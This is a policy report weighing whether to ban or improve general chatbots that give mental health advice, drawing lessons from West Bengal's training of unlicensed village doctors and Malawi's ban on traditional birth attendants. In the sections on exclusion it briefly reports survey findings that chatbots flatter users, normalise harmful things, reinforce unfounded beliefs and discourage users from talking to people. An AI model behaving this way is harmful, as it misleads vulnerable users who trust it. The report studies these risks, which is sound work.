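# Upgrade or exclude? Governing general-purpose chatbots that already give mental health advice

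## How people use general chatbots for mental health, and the choice regulators face

A general-purpose chatbot is an AI system sold for any kind of conversation rather than as a health product. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI are similar. People use them to search for information, write emails and amuse themselves, and many also ask for advice about panic attacks, loneliness, a death in the family or thoughts of suicide. No regulator has certified these systems to give that kind of help, and governments disagree over whether to forbid it or try to improve it. Health ministries in Asia and Africa have faced a similar problem for decades, because many of their citizens go to unlicensed village doctors, birth attendants and healers for treatment.

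### How many people do this

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health depend a good deal on the wording of the question and on who is surveyed. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults about using chatbots for emotional support or advice. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked about mental health "information or advice", which also covers someone who once looked up the symptoms of depression. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of young people only. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) gives the share among people who already use generative AI, which is naturally higher than the share among the whole population.

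| Source | Who answered | When | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults | February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | February–March 2026 | Seeking mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| RAND | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | Using chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
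| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Reported November 2026 | Emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health | Nearly a third |

KFF also asked what people had done with the AI. Eleven percent of adults had looked up symptoms or general information, 11% had asked for advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal problems as they might with a companion. That 9% is close to Pew's figure of a tenth, so a fair guess is that about one American adult in ten has talked to AI as people talk to a counsellor, and that a somewhat larger group asks it factual questions.

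Young people are far more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 say they do, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. RAND's latest figure for 12- to 21-year-olds, up from 13.1% a year earlier, represents about 8.2 million people and almost equals the 19.8% who had received professional counselling. Of the young people who used chatbots this way, 63% had told nobody.

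Surveys rely on what people are willing to report, but OpenAI can analyze the conversations themselves. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), so these shares amount to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

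Both totals are rough, because OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases and the same person can be counted in both. They are also a year old. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 1.2 billion weekly users for December 2026, so the same shares would now mean 1.8 million and 840,000 users. The shares may have changed, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives only a newer user count, not newer percentages.

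### Why people choose a chatbot

People may turn to chatbots because therapy costs too much and takes too long to get. Mental health care is scarce in the United States. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that nearly half of adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024, and that over 163 million Americans, close to half the population, live in areas short of mental health providers.

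Their own survey, from November 2026, suggests a different explanation. It recruited 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had also had recent mental health problems; about half had had suicidal thoughts in that year. The most common reason for turning to a chatbot, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Fear of judgement or misunderstanding came next. Far fewer chose cost (30.7%) or being unable to get care soon enough (29.2%). Only 40.1% had no one they trusted to talk to. About a fifth (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to watch him if she went into hospital.

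This sample may understate how much access matters, because 71.3% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and people who have a therapist are unlikely to name the lack of one. In KFF's poll of the general public, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, against 14% of the insured. KFF asked about reasons for physical and mental health use together. The most common major reason was wanting a quick answer, named by 65% of users, while 36% named privacy. But among users under 30, 38% cited having no regular provider or not getting an appointment, and 29% cited cost.

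People who use general chatbots for mental health seem to fall into at least two groups. Some already receive care and use the chatbot between appointments, or for things they would rather not tell people. Others receive little care. Nobody has measured the size of either group well. KFF found that 58% of those who asked AI about mental health did not go on to see a professional, but that figure is based on 234 people and doesn't show how many would have seen one without using AI.

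### General chatbots, therapy apps and companions

RAND asked about ChatGPT and Gemini in the same question as Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. These products differ, so evidence about one does not easily apply to another.

A therapy app has a built-in treatment. Woebot delivered lessons from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Therabot, a newer app, is a generative chatbot that experts tuned for mental health treatment and then evaluated in a randomised trial. A companion character, on Character.AI or Replika, plays a friend, a partner or another figure in the user's life, and the company sells the continuing relationship. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship, fewer than half as many as use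 them for emotional support.

People who discuss their mental health with a general-purpose chatbot usually did not go looking for a mental health service. They were already using the chatbot for something else when the conversation turned to something painful. This is a large part of its appeal, and also why regulators can learn so little about such use from trials of therapy apps. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that those trials use specialised systems and tend to leave out people at high risk. People can also drift from one kind of use to another. Although ChatGPT is not a companion product, OpenAI estimated that a further 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

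### The two kinds of law that certify care

In the United States, each state decides who may call themselves a psychologist, counsellor or clinical social worker, and usually also who may do the work that goes with the title. To get a licence, a candidate typically needs a graduate degree, a long period of supervised practice and a pass in an examination. A state board can hear complaints and suspend or withdraw the licence, and anyone who practises without one risks a penalty. Patients therefore know that their therapist was vetted and can be disciplined. Legislators wrote these statutes for people. A chatbot cannot sit the examination or lose a licence, and it is far from obvious when a company whose software comforts and advises people is practising therapy.

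Medical device law applies to products, including software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it, and how it treats a product depends largely on intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, describe two tiers. The FDA strictly regulates software for diagnosing or treating mental illness, while the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, regulates tools for general well-being fairly lightly. After interviewing experts in health policy, ethics and technology, they compare a tool in the lighter tier to a yoga instructor, who leads the class but guarantees no result, unlike a primary care doctor, who is responsible for the treatment. ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers for general conversation, has stayed out of the strict tier. Makers intend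 tools outside that tier for people without a diagnosed mental illness or suicidal thoughts, but many of the users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues had both.

The certified channel is care from a licensed professional or from a medical product that a regulator has authorised. Everything else people do about their health falls outside it.

### Exclusion and upgrading

Informal providers give health care without the qualification or licence the law requires. A health ministry that finds many of them at work has two broad options, exclusion and upgrading. Exclusion means forbidding a provider or system to give a kind of care. Upgrading means accepting that the provider or system will go on giving care and trying to improve it, for instance through training, supervision or technical changes. Governments often combine the two, but the arguments are clearer when each option is considered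 separately.

Those who favour exclusion can argue that a person in distress is badly placed to tell good advice from advice that feels good, which is why states license therapists. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of quality. Ninety-two percent of the young users in the RAND survey called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warned that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. The harm may also fall on the people least able to bear it. Varadarajan and colleagues asked whether a chatbot had ever normalised something harmful, discouraged the user from talking to other people or professionals, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Just over half the participants reported at least one of these, as did 90.5% of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the others but more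 harm, and heavier use did not explain the difference. These findings rely on people's recollections, and the inpatient group is tiny, but a rise in average quality could easily hide greater harm to vulnerable users.

Tolerating uncertified chatbots may also discourage certification, since a firm that can offer the same help without a certificate has little reason to pay for one. Woebot, which once operated in over 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval. According to Cooper and colleagues, this was partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate such a system, and partly because of competition from chatbots whose makers had not sought approval.

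The case for upgrading mostly concerns what happens to users. A ban adds no therapists, so its effect depends on displacement, meaning whether users who lose access to a provider or system turn to professional care, another informal source, or nothing. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports on a small September 2025 poll with 353 respondents who had used AI for mental health. If the chatbots were gone, 74% said they would have someone else to talk to, and 17% said they would have no one. The 74% probably overstates how many would talk to someone, because fear of being a burden keeps many people quiet. Powell (2026), in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, reports a survey researcher's view that chatbots may help fill the gap left by the shortage of clinicians, provided the chatbots' advice is sound.

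The most natural improvement is to have the chatbot refer people to professionals, but this may help less than one would hope. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89.1% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and almost all of those approved. Yet the researchers detected no link between such suggestions and contacting a professional. Suggestions to turn to a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person. This is correlational evidence from one survey, so it cannot settle the matter, but regulators should not count a referral as care.

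A ministry has to train village doctors a few at a time, and some of them will forget or ignore what they learn, whereas OpenAI can change how ChatGPT behaves for every user with one update. A bad update spreads just as fast. Regulators still face the same choice as in the older cases, whether to upgrade or exclude, and three questions about how that choice turned out also apply to chatbots.

One question is whether the care people received got better or worse. Tests may not show this, because a provider can pass one at the end of a course without changing how they treat patients, and a chatbot can do well in trial conversations but badly late at night with someone who has been typing for hours.

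Another issue is legitimacy, or how far people trust and use a provider. A legitimacy effect is a rise in use or trust that comes from official or apparent approval rather than better care. A framed certificate on a clinic wall or a health label on a chatbot might produce one. Public opinion could still change. KFF found that 62% of those who had used AI for mental health advice trusted it at least a fair amount on the subject, compared with 16% of those who had not. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults under 30, the age group that most often seeks emotional support from chatbots, thought chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness.

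The last is whether the state could enforce the policy. A ban needs inspectors who can find offenders and officials willing to act against them, and a training requirement needs someone to check what providers do after the course. In principle, chatbots should be easier to police than unlicensed healers, because a handful of companies run the popular chatbots while the healers may number in the thousands. But a user whom one chatbot turns away can open another within a minute, and most young users have told nobody that they use one.

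## West Bengal: training unlicensed village doctors

In rural India, people without medical qualifications give more than 70% of primary care, although the law forbids it. West Bengal, an eastern state of about 91 million people, decided in 2016 to train them rather than try to shut them down. The decision followed an experiment by Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, reported in *The impact of training informal health care providers in India* (2016). They offered a nine-month course to a randomly chosen half of a group of village doctors, then sent actors posing as patients to the clinics of both halves. Those offered the course gave the right treatment more often than the others, but handed out just as many unnecessary medicines.

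### Who the village doctors are

A typical informal provider in West Bengal is a man of about 40 who has practised for 13 years. Of the 304 in the trial, 95% were men, 62% had finished high school and three-quarters had no formal training. *Evaluation of RHCP Training Programme* (Mukherjee, 2015) found the same average age and experience among providers in areas the course had not yet reached, so the trial's volunteers do not look unusual in either respect.

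Most of the village doctors learned the work from qualified doctors. Gautham, Spicer and colleagues (2021), in *What are the challenges for antibiotic stewardship at the community level?*, surveyed 291 informal providers in two districts, including Birbhum, where the trial took place. About 84% had worked as a doctor's assistant. Nearly all ran a small clinic that looked much like a doctor's, with a stethoscope, a blood pressure monitor and a cabinet of medicines. Most of their patients were poor and lived within five kilometres. Few patients had a doctor that close. The 203 villages in the trial had 11 public health centres and at least 360 informal providers.

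The Indian Medical Council Act of 1956 made it illegal for these village doctors to practise. By contrast, according to Das and colleagues, clinicians without a full medical degree have an official role in 25 of 47 sub-Saharan countries, and some perform caesareans. India's medical establishment has fought every attempt to create such a role. When the state of Chhattisgarh started a three-year diploma for rural practitioners, opponents argued that it diluted standards and forced the state to end it.

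So exclusion was already the law, but officials did little to enforce it. State medical councils regularly round up "quacks" and file complaints, but the trade still thrives, according to an article that Gizmodo Australia republished. *Informal Providers* (2022), a review of South Asian health care, attributes this to weak state capacity and the support that providers have among villagers and local politicians. Gautham and colleagues report that regulators feared heavy penalties for illegal antibiotic sales would damage rural health care, but legal barriers also kept them from helping the sellers use antibiotics better.

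### The course and the experiment

The Liver Foundation, a public health organisation in West Bengal, had run courses for village doctors in Birbhum for some years before the trial. Its head, the liver specialist Abhijit Chowdhury, is one of the trial's four authors. MIT News reported in 2016 that the state helped pay for the research. The foundation and the state both had an interest in a good result, so the precautions in the trial's design matter more than usual.

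The course ran two days a week for nine months, with 72 sessions totaling 150 hours. Doctors with long rural experience taught it in Bengali in the district capital, 9 to 45 km from the providers' clinics. They covered anatomy, common illnesses, first aid and emergencies, and above all stressed when to send a patient to a hospital and how to avoid doing harm. The providers paid nothing and received a meal and $1.30 for travel at each session. The course cost about $175 per trainee. Trainees received no certificate, and the foundation told them from the start not to think of themselves as qualified doctors.

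The foundation invited 360 providers, and 304 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly chose 152 of them to start the course in January 2013 and asked the other 152 to wait until the evaluation was over. Because the groups were chosen at random, a later difference in how they treated patients should come from the course.

That difference is hard to measure. A written test would not show how a provider treats patients, a provider may behave better when observed, and each provider sees different patients. The researchers therefore relied mainly on standardized patients, trained actors who visit a provider unannounced with a fixed set of symptoms, so that care can be scored. They spent 150 hours preparing 16 actors for three cases. In the first, a man in his forties said he had felt chest pain that morning, and his answers to the right questions pointed to angina, a sign that the heart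 is short of blood. In the second, a younger adult had struggled to breathe the night before and described symptoms of asthma. In the third, a father wanted medicine for a child at home with diarrhoea, which the right questions would reveal to be dysentery.

The actors did not know who had taken the course. The teachers and the providers did not know which illnesses the actors would present, so the teaching could not be tailored to them. Earlier trials had mostly tested informal providers on the conditions they had just studied. The visits began three to six months after the last class, late enough that providers could have forgotten some of the material. The actors reached 267 of the 304 providers, and none of the providers detected them. They also paid 33 visits to the public doctors in the same villages. Observers sat in each informal clinic for a day and recorded 2,311 consultations with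 real patients.

An actor can fake only an illness without visible signs, and cannot undergo an invasive examination. The actors also presented only three conditions, while a provider may see dozens. The observers' records partly make up for these limits, though they cannot show whether a diagnosis was right.

### What the course changed

The main score, correct management, is lenient. A provider passed the asthma case by giving an inhaler or a corticosteroid or by referring the patient, the chest pain case by giving aspirin or referring the patient, and the diarrhoea case by asking to see the child or recommending oral rehydration salts. Providers who also gave unnecessary medicines still passed. A stricter score required the right treatment and nothing unnecessary. Independent doctors also graded each treatment without knowing who had given it. The effect column in the table adjusts for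 the provider's age and the type of case, and the brackets give the 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Control group | Offered the course | Effect of the offer, in percentage points | Public doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct management | 52.0% | 59.8% | +7.9 (0.4 to 15.5) | 66.7% |
| Recommended questions and examinations completed | 27.3% | 31.4% | +4.1 (1.7 to 6.5) | 20.2% |
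| Graded average quality or better | 11.4% | 17.4% | +6.2 (1.6 to 10.7) | 18.2% |
| Correct management with nothing unnecessary | 10.9% | 12.4% | +1.2 (−3.6 to 6.0) | 9.1% |
| Any unnecessary or harmful medicine | 70.7% | 70.1% | −0.4 (−7.0 to 6.2) | 87.9% |
| Antibiotics, all three cases | 47.7% | 48.5% | +1.1 (−5.5 to 7.7) | 66.7% |
| Antibiotics for asthma or angina | 33.1% | 33.7% | +0.9 (−6.7 to 8.6) | 63.6% |

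Offering a course led to correct treatment for roughly one more patient in thirteen. The confidence interval nearly includes zero, so the true effect could be very small or twice as large. The evidence for better questioning and examination is stronger. Observers also saw this improvement with real patients, with providers from the training group asking 13% more of the recommended questions and carrying out 18% more of the recommended examinations. The gain in correct treatment was clearest for chest pain. Scores for the other two conditions also improved, but the trial was too small to show much about each illness separately.

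The training did not change how often providers gave unnecessary medicines. In both groups, seven in ten visits ended with at least one, and providers gave out an average of 2.2 medicines per visit. A third of patients with asthma or angina got antibiotics, which almost never help with either condition. Only about one in eight visits to providers in the training group ended with the right treatment and nothing else.

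The public doctors are an imperfect benchmark. Their rate of correct case management was 14.7 percentage points higher than the control group's, and the course closed about half of that gap. But with only 11 public clinics, the confidence interval runs from −1.0 to 30.4 points, so even the public doctors' lead is uncertain. They spent 1.7 minutes with each patient, about half as long as the village doctors, and asked fewer of the recommended questions. They also gave antibiotics 19 percentage points more often. But none of their 33 treatments received the lowest grade, compared with 14.2% in the control group and 10.2% in the training group.

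Das and colleagues think the public doctors knew more but made little effort, and they point to earlier work in which the same doctors gave much better care in their private practices. If they are right, a village doctor who catches up with a public clinic after 150 hours of training has matched doctors who were making little effort, and has not learned what a medical school teaches.

### Invited or attending

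The 7.9-point difference covers everyone given a place on the course, including people who rarely attended. Average attendance was 56%. This comparison, called intention-to-treat, is the fair one because the researchers randomly assigned places, not attendance. Comparing only frequent attenders with the control group would mix the effect of the classes with other differences between frequent attenders and everyone else.

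There is still a way to estimate what full attendance would have done. If a place on the course changed a provider's work only through the sessions he attended, and nobody in the control group attended any, then the effect of the offer is the effect of the whole course watered down by absence:

effect of attending every session = effect of the offer ÷ share of sessions attended

Dividing 7.9 by 0.56 gives about 14 points. The paper's regression, which covers only the providers the actors reached, gives 13.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 25.8. A gain of that size would have brought the village doctors level with the public ones.

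The calculation also assumes that each session adds about the same amount, but the attendance records cast some doubt on this. Providers who attended fewer than 40% of the sessions did no better than the control group. Above that point, scores rose with attendance, and at 90% they came close to the public doctors' scores. This pattern is suggestive at best, because more motivated providers probably attended more, but it fits the idea that a few scattered classes achieve nothing.

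Which figure matters to a health ministry depends on what it can change. Distance from the classroom was the best predictor of absence, and rain also kept people away. The authors estimate that attendance might reach 80% if every provider had a centre within five kilometres, though they call the assumption behind this "brave". But 56 of the 360 invited providers never signed up, and if the course would not have helped them, the average gain across all 360 falls to 6.5 points.

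### Why the unnecessary medicines stayed

One of the course's stated aims was to cut needless medicines and antibiotics, so the most likely reasons it failed to do so lie outside the classroom.

One is income, because patients pay the village doctor a single price for the consultation and the medicine together. In the trial, 97% of providers dispensed drugs themselves, and 83% of the medicines patients received came from the provider's own stock. Gautham and colleagues found that 95% dispensed antibiotics and charged for these, rather than for the consultation alone. *Rule-Breaking and Rulemaking* (Jung, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) quotes a village drug seller who said that without antibiotics "I have to close the chamber and stay hungry", the chamber being his clinic. Sales representatives also encourage providers to dispense by offering free samples and discounts.

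Income would explain why the course added good care without removing bad care. Among providers in the training group, the use of rehydration salts rose by 9.5 points, aspirin by 7.5 and steroid inhalers by 5.2. Providers can sell all three, but they lose a sale when they leave out an antibiotic. Referrals for chest pain also rose, by 8.0 points. A provider who refers a patient may lose that patient's business but gain training, since private doctors often teach informal providers in exchange for referrals, according to Gautham and colleagues.

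Money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the public doctors gave out even more unnecessary medicine. Patients' expectations could explain why both groups overprescribe. Abhijit Banerjee, the economist on the team, says in Asian Scientist's *Training Informal Healthcare Providers In India* that patients want drugs and feel cheated if they leave without any. Informal providers may also overprescribe because they imitate doctors. Jung and colleagues found that they study the prescriptions their patients bring back from qualified doctors and copy them for the next person with similar symptoms, often without knowing the reasoning behind them. A course that tells them to prescribe less therefore contradicts the doctors they look up to and mainly learn from.

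The trial does not show how much each of these contributed, but all three suggest that better knowledge will not remove a harmful practice that pays the provider and pleases the patient. Das and colleagues mention studies in which separating the sale of drugs from diagnosis sharply cut antibiotic use, and many Western countries forbid primary care doctors to profit from drug sales. That is hard to do in a village where the provider is the only person selling drugs. Jung and colleagues would prefer to put pressure on the wholesalers and marketing companies further up the supply chain.

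Research on other informal providers weakly supports the same conclusion. *Medication safety in older adults in India*, a 2026 synthesis, covers 38 attempts to improve informal providers' work in poorer countries. Most improved something, about a quarter had negative or unclear effects, and the certainty of the evidence was very low. Training without supervision seemed unlikely to be enough. Kenya tried inspecting every clinic, licensed or not, which may be a cheaper way to improve quality.

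### The doctors' objection

Indian doctors' organisations objected that training village doctors would legitimise an illegal trade and make its practitioners bolder, not that they were incapable of learning. The state of Andhra Pradesh started a large training programme in 2009 but had to abandon it in 2012 because of growing resistance from the Indian Medical Association, the main professional body. The chairman of the state's medical council predicted that after a few months of classes, providers who already broke the rules would "violate them even more". In 2016 the president of the association's Kolkata branch compared such courses to "teaching burglars how to steal more effectively".

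A trial can test the objection's prediction about behaviour, but not its principle that a state should not teach people to do what its own law forbids. According to a 2016 report in The Hindu, the Liver Foundation answered that trainees would learn to call themselves health-care workers rather than doctors and would act as doctors' assistants. This aim is reasonable but does not settle the matter, because trainees went back to clinics where no doctor supervised them.

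The trial did not support the doctors' prediction about behaviour. Providers from the training group were no more likely than the others to give antibiotics, injections or several medicines at once, either to the actors or to the real patients whom the observers watched. But The Hindu went too far in concluding that the results had "put to rest" the association's worries. The confidence interval for antibiotics in the table includes a rise of almost eight percentage points. Village doctors also break rules on much more than antibiotics. In the survey by Gautham and colleagues, 78% performed small operations such as draining an abscess, 23% delivered babies and 19% carried out abortions. The trial did not report whether the course made providers more willing to attempt these procedures. Providers who feel more competent might well be, and the harm from one botched abortion could outweigh the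 benefit of giving aspirin correctly to many patients.

### Where the extra patients came from

Providers with places on the course also saw 0.8 to 1.8 more patients a day, an increase of 7.6% to 17.0%, with no clear change in prices. At that rate, a provider could earn back the cost of the course in 66 to 210 working days. This is the worrying result for the medical association, since the course could have attracted patients by making providers seem more legitimate.

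By design, no provider in the trial had a certificate to display, which removed the most obvious way the training could have raised providers' status. But some told patients that they were closing the clinic two days a week to attend a course in the district capital, and that may have impressed people. Das and colleagues allow that patients may have come back, or sent their relatives, either because the treatment worked or because they had heard about the course and expected better care.

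There is little evidence that patients' trust was earned. *Training the Informal Health Workforce in India*, from the American policy institute CSIS, describes a visit to a trained provider's clinic, where every patient told the institute's visitors that care had improved. These were a handful of patients speaking to foreign guests in the provider's own consulting room. They could notice that the provider asked more questions and did more examinations, but they would have found it much harder to judge whether the treatment was right. They also took home as many medicines as before.

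The rise in patient numbers is also less certain than the headline suggests. Observers counted patients on a single day, and their counts give an estimate of 1.3 extra patients a day for a provider who attended every class, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.9, so there may have been no real change. Providers also recorded their own patient numbers in diaries one day a week, and the equivalent estimate from these is 3.1, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.9. But they kept the diaries in the last months of the course, when some were still closing their clinics on class days, so a few of the extra patients may have come that day because the clinic had been closed the day before.

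If the increase is real, it probably did not draw patients away from better care. Numbers rose only in villages without a public clinic, so the extra visits came either from existing patients or from people who would otherwise have gone to another informal provider. There was no sign of patients leaving public doctors, which would have hurt them most.

To tell whether patients' trust comes from better care or from the status that training confers, researchers would need to train some providers without their patients knowing, or announce a course that taught nothing. Nobody has tried this in West Bengal. The same uncertainty applies to ChatGPT Health, whose health label might change how much people trust the chatbot regardless of the quality of its advice.

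### From the trial to the whole state

In 2016 the state government ordered a similar programme across West Bengal. The first 2,000 providers were to start in 2017, according to *Training Informal Healthcare Providers to Improve the Quality of Care in India* by J-PAL, the research centre that Banerjee co-founded. NDTV (2016) reported an eventual target of 100,000. *Bengal healthcare training after Banerjee, Duflo approach* (Chakraborty, 2019) reported that by October 2019 the state was holding regular training in every district except Darjeeling and aimed to reach about 120,000 people.

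The larger programme lasted six months instead of the trial's nine, and nurses from the public health system were to teach it instead of doctors. Either change might be harmless, but the trial tested neither. The course only worked for people who attended most of the nine months of classes, so it may not work if shortened by a third.

The village doctors' status also looked different once the government took charge. NDTV reported that trainees would get no certificate, registration or money, but that the training itself was expected to bring them more patients. A few years later, some people believed the state was licensing them. In interviews from 2019 and 2020, a drug company's sales representative told Jung and colleagues that village doctors now received a licence, then added that the certificate had no legal force and that officials could still close their shops. The course also gave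 the providers no right to dispense antibiotics, but they continued to do so.

The Covid-19 pandemic raised the village doctors' standing further. In May 2021 the state gave them two days of training and enlisted them to advise patients isolating at home, under the official title *grameen swasthya parisevak*, roughly "rural health attendant". The head of one of their associations called this "a big recognition" for some 200,000 providers, according to *Informal health providers in Bengal to fight rural Covid* (Chaudhuri, 2021). Officials had sound reasons for enlisting them, since villagers already turned to them first. But the Liver Foundation had carefully withheld this kind of public endorsement, and the state gave it without regard to the quality of anyone's care.

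It is unknown whether the state programme improved that care. According to *Scaling Up Training Program for Informal Healthcare Providers in West Bengal, India*, J-PAL undertook to help design a monitoring system and document how the programme ran in its first year, but this was not a second trial. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the programme's effect on patients, or sent standardized patients back to see whether the original gains lasted. The best evidence for a programme meant for more than 100,000 people is therefore still one experiment with 304 volunteers in a single district, with results measured less than a year after the course.

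The state's attention has since moved towards formal care. As chief minister, Mamata Banerjee asked officials to consider a diploma course for doctors who would staff rural health centres, a proposal that Community Jameel's *CM Mamata Banerjee proposes diploma doctors for primary health centres* links to the trial. In August 2026 the health minister suggested that private medical colleges might each mentor about ten public health centres. The Pioneer's *Private medical colleges may mentor BPHCs under West Bengal's rural healthcare plan* (2026) describes no role for village doctors in the plan. New rules against "fake doctors" followed in October. IANS's *Bengal issues new protocols to curb appointment of fake doctors* (2026) reports that they require private hospitals and clinics to check the registration of the doctors they hire. The rules do not change the position of village doctors, who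 remain unlicensed whether or not they have been trained.

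## Malawi: banning traditional birth attendants

Malawi spent about thirty years training its traditional birth attendants and then, in 2007, banned them from delivering babies. Most are village women without a midwife's qualification who learned by delivering babies themselves or by helping an older attendant. The ban is a rare case in which a government excluded informal providers, local authorities enforced the rule, and economists measured its effects. Many women stopped using attendants, and most of those women went to clinics instead, but the economists found no statistically significant fall in newborn deaths.

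### Thirty years of training

From the 1970s, the World Health Organization (WHO) urged governments to teach traditional attendants some medicine. Malawi followed this advice, beginning in 1976, and trained about 2,000 of its roughly 5,000 attendants, according to *Piecing Together the Maternal Death Puzzle through Narratives*. The international advice later changed. *Stakeholder views on the incorporation of traditional birth attendants* reports that estimates in 1990 showed no improvement in mothers' death rates, and that in 1997 an international group on safe motherhood left traditional attendants out of its definition of skilled attendants.

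Uny, de Kok and Fustukian (2019) point out in *Weighing the options for delivery care in rural Malawi* that later reviews of training programmes in many countries found the programmes neither reduced mothers' deaths nor helped attendants deal with complications. This record is more discouraging for upgrading than West Bengal's, but the West Bengal trial measured the quality of treatment, not deaths. The training in Malawi was also short. A UNICEF spokesman told IRIN (*Malawi*, 2010) that attendants had received "two weeks training, probably less", when they needed about three months to learn to recognise complications early.

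In 2006 Malawi's health ministry reviewed the attendants' work and judged their skills inadequate, especially when complications arose. About 800 mothers were dying for every 100,000 live births. According to Ngozo (2011), in *MALAWI*, the ministry also blamed attendants for failing to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The guidelines it issued in 2007 still allowed attendants to go on "conducting deliveries only in unavoidable circumstances", but did not define these. But the villagers Uny and colleagues interviewed called the policy a "law" or "decree", and the public knew it as the ban.

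President Bingu wa Mutharika reversed the ban in 2010, saying on his return from a United Nations summit that the country should train attendants in safer methods rather than stop them. The announcement surprised nearly everyone, and IRIN reported that the change still needed the health ministry's approval and new guidelines. Women still wanted attendants after three years of prohibition. In Malombe, a village about 70 kilometres from the nearest hospital with maternity care, one attendant told Ngozo that women in labour immediately began coming to her door. In 2012 the next president, Joyce Banda, started a safe motherhood programme that proposed by-laws against giving birth at home, according to *Gendered norms of responsibility* (Lodenstein, Pedersen and colleagues, 2018).

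### How chiefs enforced the ban

Officials in West Bengal rarely enforced the law against village doctors, but Malawi's 2007 guidelines made village heads and chiefs responsible for making its ban on traditional birth attendants work. Malawian law already allowed chiefs to make by-laws and fine people who broke them. According to Lodenstein and colleagues, chiefs used the same power to make families build latrines or send their children to school.

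A resident of Pitala, in central Malawi, told Ngozo that her village had banned attendants from delivering babies and women from giving birth at an attendant's house. Offenders paid the chief anything from a chicken to a goat. She supported the rule because her daughter had bled to death in an attendant's care in 2005. Banda's government went further, with a safe motherhood programme that set out to enlist all 20,000 village chiefs and appointed "secret mothers" to keep a discreet watch on pregnant women.

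This cost the state little but burdened women. In the northern district that Lodenstein and colleagues studied in 2015, by-laws required a pregnant woman to attend antenatal care, bring her husband and give birth in a health centre. A woman who did not could be fined or denied maternity services, so the by-laws could keep women from the care they were meant to promote. Local officials supported the by-laws, but some villagers and junior health workers objected, and chiefs applied them unevenly.

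The fines also drove some attendants into hiding. Dorothy Ngoma, who headed the national organisation of nurses and midwives, said they never really stopped but "went underground for fear of being fined a goat", so nobody recorded the births and deaths they attended. The government's figures on mothers' deaths therefore need some care. Ngozo reports an official fall from 807 deaths per 100,000 births in 2007 to 510 in 2010, which supporters of the ban took as a sign of success, but the lower figure came from international projections. *A qualitative analysis of men's involvement in maternal and child health* gives 675 for 2010, down from 984 in 2004, so deaths may have been falling before the ban began.

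### Comparing places that felt the ban more and less

Comparing Malawi before and after 2007 cannot isolate the ban's effect, because donors were also paying for health workers and the country was changing in other ways. *Does a Ban on Informal Health Providers Save Lives* (Godlonton and Okeke, 2016) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places where a policy should have had a strong effect with the change in places where it should have had a weak one.

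Suppose, with invented numbers, that attendants delivered 30% of babies everywhere before the ban. Afterwards the share fell by 20 points, to 10%, in places where the ban had a strong effect, and by 5 points, to 25%, in places where it had little. If the 5-point fall reflects changes across the whole country, the ban accounts for the other 15 points. The method assumes that both kinds of place would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

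According to the study's grant application, reproduced on Grantome, the economists planned to use national household surveys from 2004 and 2010 and the location of every health facility in the country. They expected women who lived far from a hospital to keep giving birth at home despite the ban, so it should have changed less in those areas. The results held up in a stricter version of the test, which added young children as another comparison group. If something else, such as a good harvest, had improved health in the places the ban affected most, it should have helped these children too, and the method subtracts that improvement.

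The most cautious estimate is that the ban cut the use of traditional attendants by about 15 percentage points. About three quarters of those births moved to clinics and hospitals, and the rest took place with only a relative or friend to help. There was no statistically significant fall in newborn deaths on average.

### Where the women went

Malawi's ban moved about 150 of every 1,000 births away from traditional attendants, about 112 of them to a clinic or hospital and about 38 to a relative or friend. The mothers who went to a clinic or hospital were probably somewhat safer, while those who relied on a relative or friend lost whatever skill the attendant had.

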